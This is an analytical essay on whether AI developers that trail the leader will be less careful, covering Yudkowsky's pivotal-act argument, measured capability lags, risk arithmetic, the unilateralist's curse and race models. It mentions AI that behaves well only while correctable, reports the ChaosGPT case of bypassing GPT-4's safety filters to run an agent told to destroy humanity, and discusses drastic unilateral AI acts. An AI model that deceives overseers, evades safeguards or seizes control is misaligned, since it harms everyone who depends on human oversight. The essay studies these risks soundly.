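# Whether AI developers who catch up will be less careful than the leader

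## The urgency argument and the place of the claim about followers

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Several of them openly aim to build AI that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work, usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some of the worry about AGI is that people would misuse it. The worry relevant here is that it could be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, rather than by writing its goals into code, so they have to judge from its conduct what it has learned. A system that behaves well in tests may have the intended goals, or it may have learned to behave well only while people can correct it, and no test yet reliably distinguishes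 the two cases.

This fear becomes an argument about timing once there is more than one developer. Suppose the developer with the most capable AI at a given time, the leader, decides that its next system is too dangerous to run. Its restraint doesn't stop the other developers, the followers, who will reach the same capability after some delay because suitable computer chips are widely available and research results spread. That delay is the leader's lead, and if the leader means to do anything about the followers, it has to do it before the lead runs out.

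Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a version of this reasoning in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022). He argues that humanity must get alignment right on the first attempt with a system able to kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Even if one developer succeeds, the next may fail, so the first must perform what he calls a pivotal act, a drastic action that uses powerful AI to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe with theirs. His example is burning every graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which most AI runs. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power such an act would take. He thinks a milder act would not be enough, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop other developers. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, another writer's plain-language digest, likens a useful AGI to a nuclear reactor, which needs working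 safety mechanisms to avoid a meltdown.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, these ideas yield an argument for haste:

1. The leader can build AI powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe if it is misaligned, or soon will be able to.
2. Followers will reach the same capability soon afterwards.
3. Followers will handle that AI less carefully than the leader does.
4. If the leader waits, the decision whether and how to run dangerous AI therefore passes to less careful developers.
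5. So the leader should act early, by a pivotal act if need be, even with a system that it has not verified to be safe.

Step 3 is the premise that the rest of the discussion depends on. In this step, a developer is careful to the extent that it gives up speed or advantage to lower the risk of disaster.

Without the premise that followers will be less careful, the argument loses much of its force, but not all. Steps 1 and 2 alone imply that more and more developers will hold dangerous AI, and several followers would add risk even if each were as careful as the leader. But if the leader holds back, an equally careful follower would also hold back in the same position. The leader could then spend its lead on testing, and the followers would probably do the same when they reached that point. The leader's waiting amounts to leaving the decision to the followers only if they are less careful.

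Step 5 also depends on a comparison that the earlier steps do not supply. A leader that runs an unverified system must think that doing so is less risky than letting others go first. It must also think that nothing short of its own AI, such as a treaty, a regulator or an agreement among the companies, could hold the followers back.

### More developers, or more careless ones

Item 4 of "AGI Ruin" states step 2. Two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, Yudkowsky writes, "5 other actors will have the capability to destroy the world". He then describes ever weaker actors, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, gaining the same capability. If all the powerful actors held back together, he adds, they would only postpone the deadline. The argument relies on how many actors gain the capability and how weak they can be, and it does not require the sixth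 developer to be more reckless than the first. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, careful developers fail too.

He comes close to the premise at the end of the item, where he complains that the heads of some large organisations "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety", and gives Facebook AI Research as an example. But he is describing large laboratories that already existed in 2022, as evidence that voluntary restraint was not working. He makes no general claim about developers who catch up later.

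The premise itself appears in Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022). Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares AI developers to racers in a minefield where a single mine can endanger them all. He warns in the subtitle that a catastrophe could occur if they push forward too fast, and adds, "Too slow, and someone else less cautious could do it." He sorts developers into the cautious, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and the incautious, who do not. He hopes the cautious developers will always have enough power between them to stop the incautious ones from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop such AI from causing a catastrophe.

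Karnofsky's wording is weaker than step 3. He writes that someone less cautious *could* cause the catastrophe. In the longer essay that he condensed into the minefield piece, he imagines a leading company called Magma and says that any company which deploys powerful AI when Magma does not "may be less careful than Magma overall". The implied reason is a selection effect. If Magma has looked at the danger and held back, a company that goes ahead anyway has shown some sign of caring less about the danger or judging it differently. This inference covers only the followers that do go ahead, and it doesn't establish how many will or how much less careful they are.

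Much of Karnofsky's worry concerns the least careful developer among many. He writes that even if a safe system took only about 10 percent more effort to build than a dangerous one, the situation would look nerve-wracking, because so many players might try to build a system without that extra effort. This worry could apply even if the typical follower were as careful as the leader.

Karnofsky later took a firmer view of the followers' motives. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he rejected the common view that every developer would like to slow down and races only because it fears the others. He thinks too many of them want to race. If he is right, removing the fear would not be enough to make the followers careful. However, he worked at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, by the time of the interview.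 A developer that wants to win the race can also still be quite cautious.

Neither writer, then, makes the full five-step argument. Yudkowsky calls for a pivotal act, but his reasons are the number of developers and the difficulty of alignment. Karnofsky worries about less cautious developers but does not tell the leader to run an unverified system. He wants cautious developers to deploy AI only once it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and then to do so urgently. Until then, he wants them to do safety research, demonstrate the danger to others, make deals with rivals, keep risky information from incautious people, and support worldwide monitoring.

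Both still leave room for step 5. Yudkowsky's standard for success is low. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* quotes him as saying he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. A developer that adopted this standard could use a system that was very far from proven safe, although Yudkowsky thought in 2022 that nobody was on course to meet even this standard. Karnofsky's rule of thumb is that, in theory, a developer should deploy when not deploying is the greater risk. The more careless a leader believes its followers are, the less it needs to know about its own AI to satisfy this rule, so a leader convinced that they are careless enough could deploy a badly tested system.

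### How large the lead is

Step 2 is the easiest of the five steps to measure, at least for today's models. Yudkowsky allows two years for five others to catch up. Karnofsky gives his imaginary Magma between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. Most of the gaps that researchers measured in 2026 were about six months or less.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last time the world's best model was not significantly better. The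 gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026.

The method favors open-weight models. To allow for error, Epoch repeatedly resampled its test data at random and counted a model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the draws. When Epoch required the model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. A rough cross-check gives a similar figure. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

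The true gap may be even wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. Unreleased models matter a great deal to the urgency argument because a leader's lead begins when it has a capability in-house, which may be well before anyone outside can test it.

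*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked at cyber skills alone. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In one, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI regards the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and it declines to project the trend forward. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had just made some of the largest jumps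 in cyber ability it had ever recorded, and no open-weight model had yet matched them.

Other tests support that caution. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but, The Decoder reports, far behind the leading American models. The newest estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* on 16 October 2026, puts the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch's figure is higher than AISI's, but the two use different tests, so the gap has not necessarily grown since July. Nor is the figure evidence that the gap has narrowed further.

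A comparison by country gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. This adds little independent evidence, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The gaps between the leading closed developers are much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023. Epoch AI found that the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch counted 17 changes in the top place between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the middle of 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

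That count is by model, and a company's new model sometimes overtakes its own earlier one. In Epoch's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, lost first place the next month to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Still, rivals are rarely far behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released less than seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.0 to the OpenAI model's 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

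Step 2 looks sound for present systems, because a leader can expect its closest rivals to catch up within weeks and open-weight developers to catch up within roughly four to seven months. These data don't show whether the same intervals would hold for AI capable of a pivotal act. The quick turnover also raises a problem for the premise that followers will be less careful. To the extent that the lead passes back and forth between companies, the leader and its nearest followers are the same few organisations at different dates, and a company does not obviously become reckless in the weeks after a competitor's release. If followers are less careful, then either falling behind itself makes a developer less careful, or the less careful followers are mainly those that have never led.

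## What "less careful" can mean, and how much of it the argument needs

When people call a developer careful, they may mean that it is willing to give up speed for safety, that it knows how to make AI safe, that it can afford tests and safeguards, or that it avoids steps it can't undo. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The plainest form of carefulness is willingness to accept delay. A company has it if it would hold a model back for six months after a worrying test result, knowing that a rival will use the time. Skill is different from willingness to wait. A university group might be content to wait ten years, but that would not make its AI safe if nobody in the group could tell whether the system was misaligned.

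A developer also needs resources to test its systems and to stop thieves from copying them. A large company might employ hundreds of testers and protect its servers well, but still release on the date it promised its investors, whatever the testers found. Readiness to release irreversibly is also a separate matter. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't recall the copies, but it might delay for a year and test thoroughly first, while a hastier rival keeps its model on its own servers and can switch it off if something goes wrong.

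*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a related distinction, sorting AI catastrophes partly by what the developers knew and intended, for instance whether they knew beforehand that their system was misaligned. Developers who missed the misalignment lacked skill or ran too few tests, while those who knew about it and went ahead lacked the will to stop.

What a leader should do about its followers depends partly on whether they lack skill or patience. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, and that it would make the first developer to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. Shared methods would do much more for a patient follower that lacks skill than for one that skips safety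 work to save time. So if followers are dangerous mainly because they lack skill, the leader has a reason to teach them before it considers stopping them by force.

All four matter to the leader's decision only because they affect the probability that a given follower's AI causes a catastrophe. A follower that is worse than the leader in one respect may make up for it in another.

### Which followers, and compared when

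Z.ai took until June 2026 to roughly match Anthropic's February model on short cyber tasks. A fair test of whether Z.ai is less careful would compare its conduct in June with Anthropic's in February. Anthropic had stronger models by June, so if we compared the two companies' conduct in that month, Z.ai might look lax only because it had less to guard against.

The urgency argument depends on how the leader and follower compare at the same capability, because it is about who will handle a given dangerous system, and when. The follower could run a lower risk when it catches up, even if it gives up no more speed for safety than the leader did, because by then other people may have published better safety methods or found flaws that the leader missed.

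The premise is also unclear about which developers are less careful, because the lead has changed often since 2024. Suppose company A leads in January and company B leads in March. Anyone who holds the premise must believe that B is less careful than A in January, and that A is less careful than B in March. If neither company has changed its habits, at least one of those beliefs is false.

The argument concerns only the date when some developer first has AI capable of a pivotal act, and nobody knows who will lead then. Rendall and colleagues point out that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so developers who neglect safety may get there first. If they do, the leader on that date will be *less* careful than the developers behind it.

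Followers can also differ from one another in how careful they are, and Yudkowsky's argument needs only one that goes ahead. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that, of the actors able to build a stronger system, "one of them will do so". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a small example of how little the average actor's care can matter. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project got round the model's safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". The agent, known as ChaosGPT, compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets to influence people. The restraint of everyone else with access to GPT-4 made no difference to what this project did. The project had not caught up with OpenAI, though, since it was using OpenAI's own model.

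With two or more followers, chance alone makes it likely that at least one is less careful than the leader. Suppose the leader and its n followers are random draws from one population, so that a developer's rank carries no information about its caution, and no two are equally careful. Each of the n + 1 developers is then equally likely to be the least careful. The leader is the least careful with probability 1/(n + 1), so the probability that at least one follower is less careful than the leader is n/(n + 1), or 50 percent with one follower, 83 percent with five and 91 percent with ten.

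Any particular follower is still as likely to be more careful than the leader as less, so one careless follower doesn't show that followers in general are careless. If caution is normally distributed, the least careful of five followers is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the least careful of ten about 1.5. Whether a gap of that size is alarming depends on how much developers differ in caution.

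### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a leader has AI that could stop everyone else, but has tested it so little that using it now carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. Five followers will catch up within two years, the number Yudkowsky gives. Each will take the time it thinks necessary and then run its own system at an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe. If the leader waits, the chance that at least one follower causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^5, about 23 percent, so the leader should wait. If each follower carries a 10 percent risk instead, the chance is 1 − 0.90^5, about 41 percent, and the leader should act.

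Less careful followers can thus reverse the decision, but so can a larger number of followers who are no less careful. At 5 percent each, seven followers bring the total risk just above 30 percent, and ten bring it to about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum that counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. Most of them will probably never catch up, but if all of them did, a risk of just 1 percent each would make the combined risk slightly more than 50 percent.

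Total risk grows with time as well as with the number of followers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, stress that AI risks are not one-shot, and that some could arise long after somebody has built AGI. Five followers that each run a 5 percent risk twice create the same total risk as ten that each run it once.

These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. If that total risk were split evenly among five independent developers, each would carry roughly 2 to 6 percent, so assuming 10 percent each is more pessimistic than his estimate.

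How the risk is divided among the followers has little effect on the total. Suppose four of the five carry 2 percent each and the fifth carries 17 percent. The average is still 5 percent and the total still about 23 percent. The division matters much more for the remedy, because stopping the fifth follower alone would cut the total to about 8 percent. A leader that fears one reckless developer therefore does not need an act that stops everyone.

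All these sums assume that the followers' risks are independent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare several powers gambling on superintelligence to "global Russian roulette", in which each player takes a fresh chance. But developers use similar methods, and one undetected flaw could cause them all to fail. If the risks are fully correlated, either every follower fails or none does. If each follower's risk is 10 percent, the total risk is then also 10 percent, whether there are five followers or fifty.

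Even a partial overlap in risks can change the decision. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw makes every developer fail, and each follower adds enough separate risk to bring its total to 10 percent. The combined risk from five followers is then about 28 percent, compared with 41 percent if their risks were independent, so the leader should wait after all.

Yudkowsky's view is close to full correlation, since he expects careful developers to fail along with careless ones. He also thinks a developer that could bring the risk of disaster below near-certainty could probably get it below 5 percent with slightly more effort. If he is right, how patient the followers are matters much less than whether they have the technical solution. A leader without the solution is in no better position than the followers, and hurrying would not help it.

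The independent formula also leaves out learning. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify running advanced AI, applies the same formula to separate AI systems under one developer's control and treats it as naive, because developers may see one system attempt something catastrophic and fail, and then tighten their controls on the others. Followers could also learn from one another's near misses, which would lower the total risk. They would have much less opportunity to do so after an irreversible release, because nobody could withdraw the copies after a near miss.

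The calculations also assume that the leader's act stops every follower unless the act itself ends in catastrophe. Suppose each of five followers has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the act missed one of them, the total risk would be 37 percent, still slightly better than the 41 percent from waiting. If it missed two, the total would be 43 percent, and the leader would have done better to wait. Yudkowsky accepts this condition, writing that an act that stopped only Facebook AI Research might leave some open-source group to destroy the world a year later. Even stopping every follower would not bring the risk to zero if, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold, alignment addresses only one of several independent dangers, another being the misuse of AGI.

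A leader that waits will presumably still run its own system eventually, which adds further risk. If that risk is 5 percent, the total in the first example rises from 23 percent to 26 percent, which is not enough to change the decision.

The most doubtful assumption may be that the leader's intentions don't affect the followers' risk. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a company planning to shut down its rivals by force will frighten them into racing harder and taking more risks. If its plans became known and raised the risk from each of five followers from 5 percent to 10 percent, the leader would have created the danger it cites as its reason to act. Critch also expects pressure inside such a company to use its technology before competitors can defend themselves, which could raise the 30 percent as well.

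### The unilateralist's curse

Even if all developers are equally careful and want only the common good, at least one will tend to go ahead when it shouldn't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why with a model. Each of N agents can undertake an initiative that affects everyone and has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, and the agent goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

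Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If the initiative is harmful, so that V is negative, a single agent goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of the N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for the followers' total risk.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the true value is −1. A lone agent then goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50 percent with four agents and about 58 percent with five. None of the agents is selfish or biased, and their estimates are right on average, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Many other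 people could have introduced rabbits, and only one of them had to misjudge the harm for it to happen.

Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to AI, where even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A follower that runs a dangerous system may therefore look reckless even if it has the same standards as the leader and only made a larger error in judging safety. This selection effect, which doesn't require any difference in character, is the one behind Karnofsky's Magma example.

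The curse counts just as much against a leader that acts alone. A pivotal act is an initiative that one developer can take on everyone's behalf, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when nobody can reverse the result. If several companies could attempt such an act and only one thinks it worthwhile, that company has probably overestimated its value. It may trust its own system too much or think too badly of its rivals. The belief that followers will be careless can also be wrong, and the leader most inclined to act on it will tend to be the one that most overestimates their carelessness.

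With today's leads, a leader would be alone at the frontier, with N equal to 1 and no curse, for only a matter of weeks. Bostrom and colleagues also observe, when discussing who should have a vote on such initiatives, that some agents lack the means to act only because they earlier judged the initiative a bad idea and stopped developing the means. The same may hold for powerful AI. A company that has built it was probably less worried than the people who declined to, and it should count their refusal as evidence.

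An agent can correct for the curse without consulting anyone by asking what the initiative would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, much as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than its estimate because winners have usually overestimated. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above 1.

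*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents, rational or not. The objection is fair, but it does little to justify haste by a leader, because a leader escapes the curse by demanding more evidence before it acts, and so acts less often.

The alternative is to let the group decide. In the five-agent model, a majority vote among those able to act comes close to the best possible result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 could agree on guidelines. For AI, Critch suggests that companies show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation, so that no company has to act alone at the last minute.

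In the discussion under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, one reader objected that the essay does not show that a lone act is harder than getting all the major governments to act together. The objection has some force, because joint restraint has its own version of the unilateralist's curse. When a plan needs everyone's participation, any one party can spoil it, so a single optimistic follower could break a general pause. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. The reply in the thread was that the reader had left out the harm that years of planning for a lone act would do.

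*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a broader doubt, based on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity. For example, when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going, most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone action better when it turned out well, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some excess of boldness did them good. In any case, the record is a poor guide to an act that might kill everyone, because it comes from societies that survived their mavericks' mistakes and could learn from them.

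### The version the argument needs

The urgency argument requires that, at the capability that makes a pivotal act possible, the followers' combined risk exceed the risk of the leader's hurried act, counting only risk that the act would remove. This can be true even if the typical follower is no less careful than the leader. If the act carries a 30 percent risk, five independent followers must carry about 7 percent each. If it carries the 50 percent risk that Yudkowsky would tolerate, they must carry about 13 percent each. If four of the followers carry only 2 percent each, the fifth must carry about 24 percent for a 30 percent act to be worthwhile.

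How much less careful the followers must be depends on how dangerous a careful developer is. If the leader would run a 5 percent risk of catastrophe after taking its time, five followers that each run a risk of just over 7 percent are enough for the argument, so they need to be only slightly more dangerous than the leader. If the leader would run a 2 percent risk, the five must be more than three times as dangerous on average. With enough independent followers, the argument needs no difference at all. When there are few followers, it needs them to be more likely than a patient leader to cause a catastrophe at the same capability, for whatever reasons, by enough to outweigh the added risk of the leader's haste.

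## How leading or trailing changes caution in race models and experiments

Followers could be more dangerous than the leader simply because they are behind, even if all the companies had the same values and skill. A developer that trails has a reason to skip tests, since each month it saves brings it closer to first place, while a developer with a comfortable lead can give up part of that lead to work on safety. Researchers have studied this effect mostly with mathematical models, and at least once with an experiment on people.

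### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and several later papers extend its model. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

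A team gets a payoff of 1 if its AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning. Winning is worth e × s more to it than letting an equally safe rival win, because it gets s in one case and (1 − e)s in the other. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A weak team would seldom have won anyway, so it has little to lose, and it chooses less safety than a strong team does. When the gain and the loss balance, a team of capability x chooses

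s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and e = 1, the denominator is 2. A team with capability 0.5 then chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75 percent risk of disaster if it builds its AI. A team with capability 1 chooses 0.5, which means a 50 percent risk. Every team is less careful when there are more rivals. With five teams the denominator is 5, and the same two capabilities lead to safety levels of 0.1 and 0.2.

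In this version of the model, the weaker team is always less careful, although both teams have the same goals. Its carelessness never causes a disaster, because the stronger team still has the higher score (0.5 against 0.25 in the two-team example) and always builds its AI first. The leader therefore causes every disaster, mostly when all the teams are weak. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the winner's safety averages one third, so the race ends in disaster two times in three.

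The difference in caution between leader and followers depends on what the teams know. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same safety level, µ/(en), so the leader is as careful as the followers. In the example with µ = 1, this lack of knowledge lowers the risk of disaster from two thirds to one half.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and call the leader's advantage over the next team Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and staying second is worth (1 − e)s. It will overtake if

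s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore keeps its safety level at s = Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. This is the highest level it can choose without tempting the second team to overtake.

The leader's caution thus depends on its lead. In this model, a Δ of 1 is the amount of speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution. The longest lead that Epoch AI has found since GPT-4 is about three months. If dropping every precaution saved a year, a three-month lead would be a Δ of 0.25. The leader would then accept a 75 percent risk of disaster if e = 1, and a 50 percent risk if e = 0.5. These percentages mean little on their own, because nobody has measured how much time precautions take. But in this model, leads as short as today's would make even the leader reckless.

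### What a follower gives up to win

A team that wins from behind must be less safe than the leader by more than the gap between them. If the leader's safety is 0.8 and the follower trails by 0.1, the follower has to go below 0.7. This follows from the scoring rule, whatever the teams want, and may be the model's clearest support for the premise. But a follower that trails by very little can win with almost as much safety as the leader.

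Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that commits itself in advance, but their rules imply what would happen. If the lead is 0.1, e = 1, and the leader binds itself to total safety, the follower would overtake with a safety level just under 0.9, and the risk of disaster would be slightly more than 10 percent. If the leader races instead, it stays in front with a safety level of 0.1, and the risk is 90 percent. Letting the less careful follower win would be far safer for everyone. The leader races only because, with e = 1, it places no value on the follower's success.

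With e = 0.5, the leader would do better by holding back and letting the follower win, which would be worth 0.45 to it, than by racing and winning, which would be worth 0.2. But the leader would have to be unable to change its mind. Otherwise it would reduce its safety slightly to regain the lead, the follower would respond in kind, and the two would keep undercutting each other until they reached the reckless outcome. Armstrong and colleagues describe this gradual reduction in precautions as a ratchet.

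The model has an important limit as a test of the urgency argument, which is about developers that reach the same capability after the leader. In the model, the more capable team always wins and the game then ends, so no other team reaches that capability later. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI is so powerful that the rest of the field no longer matters, which amounts to assuming that the winner can carry out a pivotal act.

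### When a trailing state gambles

Real research involves luck, so a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. When m is very large, the state with the higher k always wins, as in the original model. When m is 6, a state whose k is 0.2 lower than its rival's still wins about 23 percent of the time, and when m is 2 it wins about 40 percent of the time.

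When the model includes luck, a careless laggard can cause a disaster. But luck also weakens the temptation to be careless, because giving up safety no longer raises the chance of winning by much. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both states become more careful as m falls and luck matters more, and that neither takes any risk when m is close to zero. They suggest that m is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. If so, both leader and laggard would be most careless near the end of a race.

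Safety also depends on what each side knows about its rival. When capabilities are private, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more capable states choose more safety. When capabilities are public, a laggard that is far behind may stop competing, but if it is close behind, both it and the leader cut corners on safety. In the extreme case where m is very large, the laggard's safety is the leader's multiplied by 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard is half as careful as the leader, and at 1 it takes no precautions.

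Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of a laggard taking high risks because it did not know its rival's true strength. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that it had been wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Since the United States was soon ahead, its belief that it was behind mattered more than its actual position. The case is also weak evidence about safety, because a country can build many missiles quickly without skipping precautions, and because the researchers chose their cases to illustrate the model rather than to test it.

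Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states would deploy a risky technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. The laggard cuts corners to try to gain an advantage only if the states are highly hostile and it is fairly close behind, because it then badly wants to avoid losing and has a realistic chance of winning.

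A third model for states has a similar region, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states a choice between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe in their model to be much worse than losing to the rival. Both states pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they think it would be less bad and they are nearly level. Between these outcomes, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this region "Subversion".

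Subversion is the situation the urgency argument describes, and it arises even though both states fear a catastrophe equally. If both fear it more, subversion disappears because the laggard pauses too. A leader could therefore try to convince the laggard of the danger before trying to stop it. The paper is a preprint. Because states in its model can only race or pause, every racing state is equally dangerous. The model can therefore show a laggard racing while the leader pauses, but not a laggard racing more recklessly than the leader would.

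In these models, companies that are weeks apart would count as nearly level, and the leader would be careless too. Open-weight developers several months behind are much harder to place, because whether four months counts as close depends on how much time a developer could save by cutting corners, and none of the models includes an estimate of that.

### When the follower has caught up

In these models, a follower is careless because it is behind. If the leader stops and waits, the follower catches up and no longer has that reason to be careless. This weakens the urgency argument, which depends on followers being dangerous once they have the leader's capability.

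The models disagree about what happens when the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues find that, between highly hostile states that are already close, catching up lowers the shared risk because the laggard no longer needs to gamble. Between moderately hostile states, catching up leads the laggard to use the risky technology when it otherwise would not. In the model that Armstrong and colleagues use, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety falls to zero if its lead is zero, so drawing level is the worst thing that can happen. None of these results quite supports the urgency argument, which depends on a follower that draws level and is then less careful than the leader was. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, parity removes the leader's caution as well as the follower's.

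*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed continuously rather than once, from zero (a pause) to one (a full race). Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, but more slowly than AI does in a full race. Whenever the more capable AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

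If the risk is high enough, the firms can sustain what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The follower races at full speed until it catches up with the leader. The leader may push on for a while, but then it pauses until either safety knowledge or the follower catches up. Once both have caught up, the two firms advance only as fast as safety allows. The follower's haste adds no risk because the risk depends only on the more capable firm, though it makes the follower look less careful until it catches up. After that, the follower is exactly as careful as the leader.

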